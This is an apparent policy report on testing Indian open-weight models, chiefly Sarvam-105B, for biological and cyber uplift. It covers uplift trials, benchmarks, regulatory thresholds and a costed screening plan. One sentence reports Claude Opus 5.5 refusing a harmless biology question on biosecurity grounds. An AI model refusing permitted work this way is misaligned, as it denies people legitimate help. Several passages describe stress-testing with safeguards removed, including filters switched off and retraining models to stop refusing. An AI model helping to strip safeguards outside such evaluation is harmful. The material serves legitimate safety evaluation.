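Another objection is that later models may need testing, but there is no reason to start now. The government could wait to test until a developer reaches some threshold, such as a large training run or a model built for security work. This is quite a good approach for the tests themselves, since it avoids using scarce effort on models that are very unlikely to matter.

A trigger works less well for the people who would run the tests, because they may have little time to prepare. Sarvam AI's trillion-parameter model, which would meet almost any reasonable trigger on its stated aims alone, is due in under two months. If it is delayed as badly as the company's first large model, which took eleven months instead of six, it will arrive around the end of June 2027. Even then, testers would have little time to recruit specialists, obtain secure computers, agree terms with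 the developer and practise on another model first.

The government also has to notice when a developer crosses the threshold. While it supplies the chips, it can see who is using thousands of them and for how long. But a company that rents from a private data centre with investors' money need not tell anyone. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs roughly $14 million, which Sarvam AI could already afford.

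## What has been measured about biological and cyber help from models of this class

Nobody has published a measurement of how much Sarvam-105B would help an attacker. The nearest evidence comes from the strongest models of mid-2025, which are a useful stand-in because Sarvam-105B was about level with that period's mid-range models. Novices who used those strongest models answered many more biology questions correctly on a screen but did not complete significantly more laboratory work. In cybersecurity, the models of 2025 could solve short puzzles but failed at long attacks, which the best open models of 2026 have begun to complete.

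### What models know about biology

Models do best on written questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

Open models now do well on at least some molecular biology questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes an informal comparison in which a molecular biologist asked several models to research a harmless question about preparing clinical samples, then graded their reports. He gave 85% to two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75% to the closed model Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's report cost five cents. The comparison can't establish a ranking because it used one question and one grader, and Kimi K3's grade also fell to 75%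 on a lower effort setting. Still, a test of whether an Indian model adds biological knowledge has to compare it with open models like these, as well as with the models of 2025.

### Three trials with people

Uplift depends on what a person can do with a model, so it can't be measured by the model's own score, which shows what the model knows. Three studies measured uplift by giving some people a model and others only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that people could complete on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) had experts grade written attack plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial, the most realistic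 of the three studies.

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Internet only | With a model | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Correct answers on eight sets of tasks | About 5% | About 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | 139 people with a little training | Expert grades for written plans | Grades varied by stage | No "material" improvement | Improvement had to pass tests of size and significance |
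| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Finishing three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

Accuracy on biological problems done on a screen rose a little more than threefold when novices used models. Zhang and colleagues describe these novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The novices also beat experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no model. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. The result is strong evidence that models help with biological problems on paper, but the size of the effect for other people is less certain because only ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

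**Attack plans.** Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for Amazon, tested an unreleased Amazon model. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They planned an attack on behalf of a fictional character, and the graders did not know who had used the model. To count as material uplift, a grade had to rise by at least a tenth of its scale, and the increase had to pass a strict significance test, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of earlier plans.

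Only the radiological plans met that standard, and Amazon then changed the model's training and filters until a repeat test fell below the limit. The biological plans did not meet it, but the standard is demanding, so this doesn't show that the model was useless for biology. The graders rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of biology cases, compared with 68% of radiological ones. An earlier RAND Corporation experiment with models from the summer of 2023 also found no significant difference between biological plans made with and without a model.

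Hong and colleagues gave participants 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants had to work out how to grow human cells, join pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. Together these tasks represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received training only in safety and, before they were randomly assigned to groups, in how to use language models. One group could then use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

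Four of the 77 people in the model group finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without models. With so few successes, the data are compatible with models either more than doubling the completion rate or reducing it by three-quarters. The team had expected about 40% of the model group and 19% of the internet group to finish. At the completion rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

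The partial results favour the models. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, more people succeeded in the model group. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis added after the trial, and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably gave novices some help with laboratory work, but a very large effect is unlikely.

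A trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, such as an increase from 6.6% to 9.4% in completion of the whole sequence. Repeating the trial with Sarvam-105B at the original scale would probably also be inconclusive.

It is also unclear how much laboratory uplift would change the risk of an actual attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. This is opinion rather than measurement, and the survey's respondents had greatly overestimated how many people would finish the laboratory tasks. But an attacker also needs materials, money and a way to avoid the police, so a proportional increase in risk would be surprising.

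### Why knowledge did not carry over to the laboratory

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. This is at least partly right, since both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. That is presumably because videos show what healthy cells and good technique look like.

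But many participants were also following bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection before joining them, a choice that requires a computer but no manual skill.

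The models' mistakes clearly explain part of the failure in the trial's model group. The trial recorded 56 people in that group as requesting the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which makes laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for the rest.

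Developers can correct such mistakes by improving the model, even if users' laboratory skills stay the same. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential errors and handle badly written questions better. The trial's result is therefore good evidence about models of its time but weaker evidence about current ones.

Hong and colleagues add that experts write most benchmark questions. Unlike experts, novices may not use the right technical terms or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants who used models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least, which suggests that more access would not have been enough. Benchmarks also tend to leave out the mess of real experiments. OpenAI says in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that it built a new test of 100 routine laboratory tasks partly because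 existing tests rely on images and charts selected for scientific papers.

Some biologists doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells without a teacher. But hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some steps.

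### What the trials imply for Sarvam-105B

Participants in the laboratory trial's model group could use Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 and switch between them. Sarvam-105B is unlikely to be better for this purpose than those three combined, so if they gave novices only modest help, it probably gives modest help at most.

Two of its weaknesses make that more likely. In independent testing, it often gave a wrong answer when it could have declined, and wrong answers held back many people in the trial. Also, 60% of the model group uploaded images, and Agarwal and Jain found no Indian model with a published score on image understanding.

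On the other hand, people have had another year of practice with language models, and a skilled user could connect Sarvam-105B to search tools and scientific databases. The trials also tested only novices. A trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and might get more help from it, so the results provide little evidence about attackers with that training.

The trials are also hard to use in the Indian debate because their comparison groups had internet access but no language model, whereas an attacker today can download Kimi K3. Even if people with a model did much better than those groups, that would not show that releasing Sarvam-105B gave attackers help they couldn't already get.

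### Short puzzles and long attacks

Cyber ability is easier to measure because an attack program either works or it doesn't, and testing needs no human volunteers. Testers mostly use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks a single program or system, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it must carry out a whole attack, from getting in to reaching its target.

The difference in length matters more than it might seem. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, represent a long attack as a chain in which every step must succeed:

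chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the chance of completing a step, given that the earlier ones worked. They draw on a test range with 32 steps that imitates a company's network. If a model had the same chance at every step, its results on such a range would look like this:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
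| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A model can therefore do fairly well on single steps and almost never complete an attack. A moderate improvement can also turn a model that always fails into one that often succeeds, so last year's result may no longer hold. The calculation leaves out the fact that an attacker who fails at a step can often try again, which raises the chance of success.

The models in OpenAI's gpt-oss study solved some puzzles but completed no network attack without hints. About a year later, Kimi K3 completed one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and the two studies used different networks, so they don't give a precise rate of progress. They do suggest that, within about a year, open models went from failing at such attacks to occasionally completing one.

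The best open models still trail the best closed ones, but not by much. In Agarwal and Jain's August survey, GLM-5.3 reached a little over three-quarters of the best closed model's score on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier, reached about a third. These figures exclude closed models that were released in the autumn or that companies have kept private, so the full gap is larger.

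### Where the Indian models fall

No Indian model has a published score on these cyber tests, so the nearest evidence is performance on programming tasks. Agarwal and Jain's survey shows that results for Indian models are available for shorter programming tasks but not for the longest ones.

| Test | What the model does | Best Indian score | Inkling | Best frontier model surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
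| LiveCodeBench | Solves self-contained programming problems | 71.7 (Sarvam-105B) | Not reported | 82.6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Makes changes to large software projects | Not reported | 54.3 | 79.2 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Completes multi-step tasks through a command line | Not reported | 63.8 | 88.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

On self-contained problems, Sarvam-105B is 11 points behind the leader. It scored 1.5% on TerminalBench Hard in April, which gives some idea of what the missing results might be. A model that fails nearly all such command-line tasks is very unlikely to complete a long network attack by itself. It could still explain a known flaw or write a short script, as most open models of its size can.

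That puts the March version of Sarvam-105B at or below the level of 2025's open models for long cyberattacks. There isn't enough evidence to compare EKA-1 or Sarvam AI's November update with them.

The only relevant figure on biology for an Indian model is a general science score. Sarvam-105B's score is high enough to cast doubt on the claim that the model is obviously too weak to test.

### The safeguards of 2025

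In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that it had not applied to any earlier model. These included filters to block help with biological and similar weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic applied them as a precaution. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic's trials with novices had shown notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and Zhang and colleagues say this contributed to the decision.

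OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and operate software. It treated the agent as having reached the "High" level in biology and switched on the matching safeguards, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Anthropic reported a score of 79.6 for Claude Opus 4, and Sarvam AI reported 78.7 for Sarvam-105B. The test has 198 questions, so the difference is about two questions and could easily be due to chance. By this measure, an Indian company has openly released a model about as good at science as the one that prompted Anthropic's precautions ten months earlier.

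The comparison with ChatGPT Agent is less close. Web search was central to that system, which scored 68.9 on BrowseComp to Sarvam-105B's 49.5. Someone looking for scattered technical information would have got considerably more from ChatGPT Agent.

These scores are a reason to test Sarvam-105B. Two companies with a lot of experience in biological testing ran specialised tests on models of roughly this general ability and concluded that they could not rule out serious help to novices. No such results are public for Sarvam-105B, so outsiders have even less basis for ruling out such help.

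But the scores do not show that Sarvam-105B is dangerous. GPQA Diamond is only partly about biology, and it doesn't test whether a model can help rescue a failed experiment. Developers can also improve a model's score on well-known tests without improving its practical advice by as much. gpt-oss-120B scored slightly higher than both models but stayed below OpenAI's High level in biology even after hostile training. A model with a GPQA score near 80 can evidently fall on either side of a company's threshold.

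The laboratory trial weakens the inference further. Its participants used Claude Opus 4 without the filters, alongside other leading models, and still did not finish significantly more work. This evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to take its precaution, so it may have been sensible to act on a danger the company couldn't rule out, even if that danger turns out to be very small.

### Two standards for the same score

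If a proper test found that Sarvam-105B matched Claude Opus 4's capability in biology, people would still disagree about what to do, because there are two ways to judge the result.

Under an absolute standard, a dangerous capability matters regardless of which other models have it. If a certain level of biological help justified filters and secure weights in May 2025, it justifies them in an Indian model too, even if Kimi K3 is available. Under a relative standard, a capability matters only for what it adds to what people can already get, so the same capability in March 2026 adds little if people could already download a more capable model.

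A model can be judged by the level of danger it reaches or by how much it adds to what is already available. These two standards usually agree about frontier models, because a model that reaches a new level of danger also adds to what was available. Anthropic therefore had little reason to choose between them when it released Claude Opus 4. A sub-frontier model can reach a level of danger that existing models have already reached and add nothing, and in that case the result depends on which standard is used.

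Companies' rules consider both what a model can do and how much it adds to what people could do without it. In their comparison of cyber rules, Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's thresholds as based on capability, because they describe what a model can do and don't mention what people could do without it. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on uplift and the resulting harm, measured against a world "without generative AI". OpenAI also takes into account what other developers have released when it assesses risk, so its assessment doesn't depend only on the model's own capability.

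As Google DeepMind's wording shows, a relative standard needs to name its baseline. Sarvam-105B may well add something compared with a world without generative AI, where the alternative is a search engine, but it probably adds nothing compared with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The case against testing Indian models depends on the second comparison, which is the right one for deciding what a particular release changes. A government that wants to know how much harm AI causes overall would use the first.

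An absolute standard is easier to administer than a relative one because testers can set a threshold once and check each model against it, without needing up-to-date results for every serious rival. An absolute standard also stops developers from using each other as an excuse. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds partly because a company with weak rules pressures its competitors to relax theirs.

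A fixed capability threshold becomes easier to reach over time. If it is set at the level of Claude Opus 4, a growing number of open models will cross it, including small ones that run on a laptop. India would then be placing duties on its own developers while attackers downloaded equivalent models from elsewhere. It is also unclear where the threshold should be. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical one for biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin.

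The relative standard seems the better guide for deciding whether to publish weights as long as stronger models remain available, because withholding Sarvam-105B would protect almost nobody. The absolute standard has more force for a hosted assistant such as Indus, where Sarvam AI can run effective filters at fairly low cost. If the service helps a user with a weapon, the fact that other models would have helped too is a poor excuse.

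### What result would change minds

The table lists four possible results for Sarvam-105B in a dangerous field, assuming that testers switched off refusals and gave every model the same tools.

| Result | By the absolute standard | By the relative standard |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly worse than Claude Opus 4 and o3 | Little reason for concern about these weights | Nothing added |
| Level with Claude Opus 4, but no better than open models of similar size | Reason for closer study and stronger filters on Indus | Nothing added |
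| Better than open models of similar size, but worse than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 | As above | Something added for people who can't run the larger models |
| Better than every open model | Strong reason for concern | Strong reason for concern |

For biology, the first two results are the most likely, but it is hard to tell from general scores which of them to expect. The DNA task from the laboratory trial could help. Testers could give Sarvam-105B the questions that novices asked in 2025 and see whether it repeats the old models' mistakes or avoids them, as newer models do. If it repeated them, that would be fairly good evidence that it gives novices no more help than the models in the trial, and people who worry about absolute capability ought to accept that evidence. If it avoided them, the trial would no longer be reassuring, and people who relied on it would need another reason to think that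 Sarvam-105B gives little practical help.

For cybersecurity, a multi-step exercise would be more informative than another quiz. If the model completed a simulated network attack unaided even once, that would be surprising given the April result, and it would show that the model was much more capable than its general scores suggested. Under the relative standard, it would then matter whether gpt-oss-120B or a newer rival of similar size could do the same. Repeated failure would be weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability if the testers had little experience.

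The second row of the table is the only one that further testing would not settle, because both sides could accept the score and still disagree about whether Sarvam AI had done anything that called for a safeguard.

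## What testing in proportion to the risk would involve

A government can start testing before it settles whether absolute or marginal danger matters more. It can ask for a cheap test of every sizeable release and pay for a fuller one only when the cheap test's results justify it. For Sarvam-105B, the cheap test might take three weeks and cost about $15,000, on rough assumptions. A trial with human participants would cost much more and is very unlikely to be worth running on any current Indian model.

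Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this middle position in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work for the European Commission but write in a personal capacity. Under the standard they take from European law, a regulator should learn something real about the risk from a required test, the test should be the least burdensome of those that are equally informative, and its burden should not clearly outweigh its benefit.

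One example is a model that might find unknown flaws in open-source software. In HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, the tester gives the model the piece of code that contains a planted flaw. BountyBench is closer to the work of a security professional and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws and appears to cost the most. It makes sense to run the easy test first, because a model that fails even when shown where to look is very unlikely to succeed without the hint and can be cleared. Passing does not show that a model is dangerous, since it may still be useless to an attacker without the hint.

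### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that takes a similar approach to open weights. Under it, developers would judge a release on four dimensions together.

| Dimension | What it covers | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what oversight | Anywhere, with no oversight of downloaded copies |
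| Threat source | Who might misuse it, or what might go wrong by accident | Mainly groups with a good workstation |
| Enabling capability | What a skilled, well-funded group could get out of the weights | Not publicly measured |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can prevent harm and recover from it | Depends on defences such as bank security and checks on DNA orders |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than the society can absorb. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones: green, yellow and red. A developer can publish a green model in full, with ordinary documentation. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, for example to approved researchers first. A developer should hold back a red model.

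The framework gives no formula for combining the dimensions, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard to assess because it differs between countries, and downloaded weights can be used in any of them. An Indian developer that considered only India's defences would miss part of the risk.

Tse and colleagues set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones because a developer cannot screen the users of downloaded weights or restore safeguards that somebody has removed. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, since a professional team can do it once and share the altered model. Anterola and colleagues express the same idea with a multiplier:

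expected harm under a release condition = exposure multiplier × expected harm through a public online service

The multiplier is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. If open weights doubled exposure, a developer staying under a fixed limit could publish only models with at most half the expected harm it would accept in a hosted one. Nobody has measured the multiplier, and Anterola and colleagues call their values illustrative.

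The framework covers only open models close to the frontier in risky fields, so it does not strictly apply to Sarvam-105B. Tse and colleagues ask only for a simplified evaluation of releases well below the frontier, because intensive testing would burden the open-source community and reveal little. But they allow a green rating only if the risk is also acceptable for versions without safeguards. A simplified test of Sarvam-105B therefore still has to give some idea of what an altered version could do, even if only by comparison with a similar model.

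A developer should repeat the affected tests after a material change to the model's training data, later-stage training, architecture, tool use or release method. Sarvam AI's November update probably included at least one such change, so testing should start with the newer weights. Moving a model from a hosted service to open weights would also call for re-testing, even if the model had not changed.

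*Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers of openness, but bases them on "demonstrated safety", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A small company would find that standard hard to meet, because tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. For a model well behind the frontier, it is more reasonable to ask whether it does better than its peers on such tests.

### Where legal thresholds fall

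Existing laws mostly use training compute to decide which models need close attention. Sarvam-105B's training took roughly 7.4 × 10²³ operations.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ operations (indicative) | None | About 7 times above |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | None | About 14 times below |
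| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year for the fullest duties | About 135 times below |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year | About 135 times below |

Sarvam-105B probably counts as a general-purpose model under European law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a model for download in the EU puts it on the market there, even if the developer is based elsewhere. The resulting duties cover documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, but don't include testing for biological or cyber capability. A developer who releases a model under a free licence can be exempt from most of the documentation.

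The law requires those tests only for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can add a smaller model if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. Sarvam-105B clearly doesn't qualify. Sarvam AI's planned trillion-parameter model would probably stay below the threshold too, based on the earlier estimate of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

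Neither American law covers Sarvam-105B, however much Sarvam AI earns, because both apply only to developers of very large models. Anterola and colleagues note that both laws define catastrophic risk by its consequences, as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The laws rest on the assumption that smaller models are unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

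Compute is easy to measure, and a compute threshold spares small developers, but compute is a crude measure of danger. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher European threshold to help local companies. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were on course to exceed the existing threshold, and that the Commission still had not committed to changing it.

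For India, a compute threshold would have the opposite problem of missing the models that most warrant testing. Training an existing model further on attack code takes a small fraction of the compute used to build it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes triggers that combine a model's capabilities with its results on safety benchmarks. An Indian rule could do something similar and also consider a model's purpose, so that a cyber-defence model would need testing at any size.

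### Europe's lighter route for similar models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not introduce a materially different way of causing serious harm. It must not score higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, allowing for a negligible margin of error and for small gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences, for example in its architecture or safeguards, that would make it materially more dangerous. If the reference model later stops qualifying as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the full assessment.

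The rule works best within one company's range of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer releasing Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and gives the two smaller models similar protections, it needs to do little more for them. By the same logic, Sarvam AI could test Sarvam-105B properly and then do very little for Sarvam-30B.

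Using gpt-oss-120B as the reference for Sarvam-105B would be much harder. A reference must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B that August, so it would need to have gone through the full assessment. The developer must also know the reference model well, and Sarvam AI can inspect gpt-oss-120B's weights but not its training data. Sarvam-105B also beats gpt-oss-120B on Tau2, a test of multi-step tool use that a strict assessor might well consider relevant.

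Oddly, an older model such as DeepSeek R1-0528 would satisfy the date rule without anyone having assessed it. But Sarvam-105B scores far higher than R1-0528 at web search, so that comparison would probably fail too.

The Code does not bind Sarvam AI for this model, and India could adopt a looser version. The useful part is running the same quick tests on both models, leaving a safety margin and explaining any differences. The Code also lets a developer that cannot find outside evaluators after reasonable efforts go without them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes. India should be careful about copying that exemption, because it has so few evaluators that almost every developer could claim it.

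### Three steps for Sarvam-105B

Nobody appears to have published what such tests cost. The estimates below assume $5,000 a month for a specialist in India, $2 an hour for one H100 chip and $5 an hour for each trial participant. They leave out secure premises and the time it takes to recruit a team.

| Step | Staff | Time | Likely cost | What starts the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening against a tested peer | 2 engineers, with a biologist and a security specialist for a week each | 3 weeks | $15,000 | Scores level with the peer or better, or too many refusals to tell |
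| 2. Capability test without safeguards | 4 engineers, with 2 biologists and 2 security specialists for half the time | 2 months | $106,000 | A clear lead in biology over every open model of similar size |
| 3. Trial with people, on a computer | 3 researchers and 200 participants | 6 months | $110,000 | None |

#### Screening

The testers would give Sarvam-105B and gpt-oss-120B the same harmless questions about biology and computer security, some laboratory procedures with mistakes to find, and a few dozen hacking puzzles. Some of the questions would be in Hindi and Tamil. gpt-oss-120B is a good comparison because OpenAI has already tried to make it dangerous, but the testers should also include the best newer open model of similar size, since attackers can use that too. Renting eight chips for two weeks would cost about $5,400, and the rest of the cost would be staff time.

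Testing would stop in any field where Sarvam-105B did clearly worse. With 1,000 questions and scores around 60%, that means trailing by more than about four points. With 40 puzzles and a success rate near 20%, it means trailing by about 18 points, so a short set of puzzles will often be inconclusive. Based on April's results, testing of the March weights would probably have stopped at this stage for cybersecurity but not for biology, where the general science scores are nearly level. The November weights could do better in both fields.

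Parity in screening is a reason to continue testing. A model that only equals its peer adds little risk, but a tie on easy, harmless questions doesn't show that the two models would be equally useful for a difficult task. Screening can also miss a narrow skill that none of the questions cover.

#### Testing without safeguards

In the second step, the testers would train both models to stop refusing requests and would give them search and programming tools. They would then set longer tasks, such as diagnosing failed experiments from unpublished procedures and attacking simulated networks. Specialists would grade the long answers without knowing which model wrote them.

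Retraining every parameter of a model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For Sarvam-105B, that is 1.7 terabytes, roughly the memory of 22 H100s. Thirty-two H100s for a month would cost about $46,000. Casper and colleagues note that the cost of retraining makes it hard to test altered versions of many models, which is a good reason not to start with retraining.

Under the European Code, testers should be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers they have in mind. The budget here might match that of a small group with a workstation, but it is far below the million dollars or more that OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker. The test could therefore miss what a better-funded group could do, or what anyone could do in two years with better methods.

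#### A trial with people

A trial makes sense only for biology, because testers can measure hacking directly by running longer simulated attacks. The testers should set the threshold before seeing any results. A reasonable threshold would be that Sarvam-105B, without safeguards, clearly beats every open model of similar size at both diagnosing failed experiments and planning long procedures.

Participants would then work on harmless biological problems on a computer in three groups, one using Sarvam-105B, one using the best open model of similar size, and one using only the internet. The second group matters most for measuring marginal risk, and the earlier trials had no comparable group. Paying 200 people for 20 hours each would cost $20,000. The trial would still provide little evidence about trained biologists, or about whether success on a computer carries over to a laboratory.

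A laboratory trial would be out of proportion to the risk. It would need about 3,000 participants to detect a moderate effect. If each attended 39 four-hour sessions, as in the 2025 trial, their time alone would cost about $2.3 million.

#### Whether the steps are worth the money

The order of the steps matters because the second costs $106,000. In the invented example from the case against testing, a new release had a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a perfect test was worth $40,000 for each year of harm avoided, so going straight to the second step would be hard to justify.

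Suppose that screening flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is then:

0.02 × 0.8 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14%

That is seven times the original chance, so an accurate second step is worth about $280,000 for each year of harm avoided, well above its cost. Only about one release in nine would reach that step, so the first two steps would cost an average of about $27,100 per release and avoid about $32,000 of expected harm a year. That is close to breaking even in the first year, though different assumptions would change the result a lot. It suggests that screening first is a much better use of money than testing every release in full.

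The results for Sarvam-105B would come too late to affect the release of its weights. They could still lead to better filters on Indus, Sarvam's assistant, and provide a baseline for the trillion-parameter model. The three weeks of screening for that model could fit between the launch of a hosted version and the publication of the weights.

### Who could run the tests and who could require them

Sarvam AI's own engineers could do most of the screening, and an outsider could repeat part of it. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, is the obvious body to check the cyber results because it already uses models to find flaws. The Indian Institutes of Technology have people who know how to run language models. Biology screening is harder to staff, although the National Institute of Virology in Pune has relevant specialists.

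Under the European Code, a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field qualifies someone as an evaluator. Plenty of people in India meet that standard, but far fewer will have experience of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute should eventually coordinate this work, but it has a conflict of interest. The IndiaAI Mission, which hosts the institute's hub, pays for much of the computing behind Indian models and led an investment in Soket AI. If the institute judged whether those models were safe to release, it would be judging models its host had funded. A separate reporting line, or an outside reviewer with access to the full results, would reduce this conflict.

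The state could require screening without a new law by making it a condition of subsidised computing. A developer that trained a model on discounted chips would have to file the results before publishing the weights, and again after a material change. The mission could pay for the testing itself, since a $15,000 test would cost about 0.01% of BharatGen's award of Rs 989 crore (roughly $113 million).

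Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue in *Sovereign AI* that India is building its own computing and models without a coordinated way to govern how those models change after release. They also recommend "safeguarded procurement", and government departments could refuse to buy a model that had not been screened. That would cover companies that train on private chips but want public customers. Only a law could cover a company that needed neither subsidies nor government contracts.

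### The missing consultation paper

The government's position on an AI law changed within a year. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that existing laws and sector regulators were enough to govern AI. By July 2026, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation, and he expected the rules to take some time, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

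On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper would form the foundation of India's regulatory framework for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). He also said that governing AI would require technology as well as legislation, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks now warranted a law. He urged the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, but gave no draft obligations.

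The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, when Hindustan Times reported that the ministry was citing developments in advanced AI models. The delay could help if it leads officials to consider dangerous capabilities as well as deepfakes. But nothing public shows whether the paper will mention capability tests or treat Indian models differently from foreign ones. Sarvam AI could easily release its next large model before any law is passed, so attaching a testing condition to computing or procurement is more practical for now.

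### Too little, or too much?

People worried about catastrophic misuse could fairly say that this plan offers little reassurance. An inexperienced team might fail to bring out a model's full abilities and then clear it. A developer might choose a peer that makes its model look safer, or train on the published questions. The plan would catch some of these problems if an outsider chose the peers, kept some questions private and first reproduced known results for a foreign model. Even then, it would miss any danger that nobody thought to test for. A pass should therefore mean only that the model did no better than its peers on these tasks, and a developer should not advertise it as proof of safety.

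Small developers have the opposite complaint, that testing is too burdensome. Sarvam AI's core language-model group has about 15 people, so it would notice losing two engineers to testing for three weeks. Other teams are smaller, and an uncertain delay could worry them more than the expense. Mougan and colleagues think regulators should weigh a test's burden against the developer's size, and the European Code allows simpler compliance for small companies.

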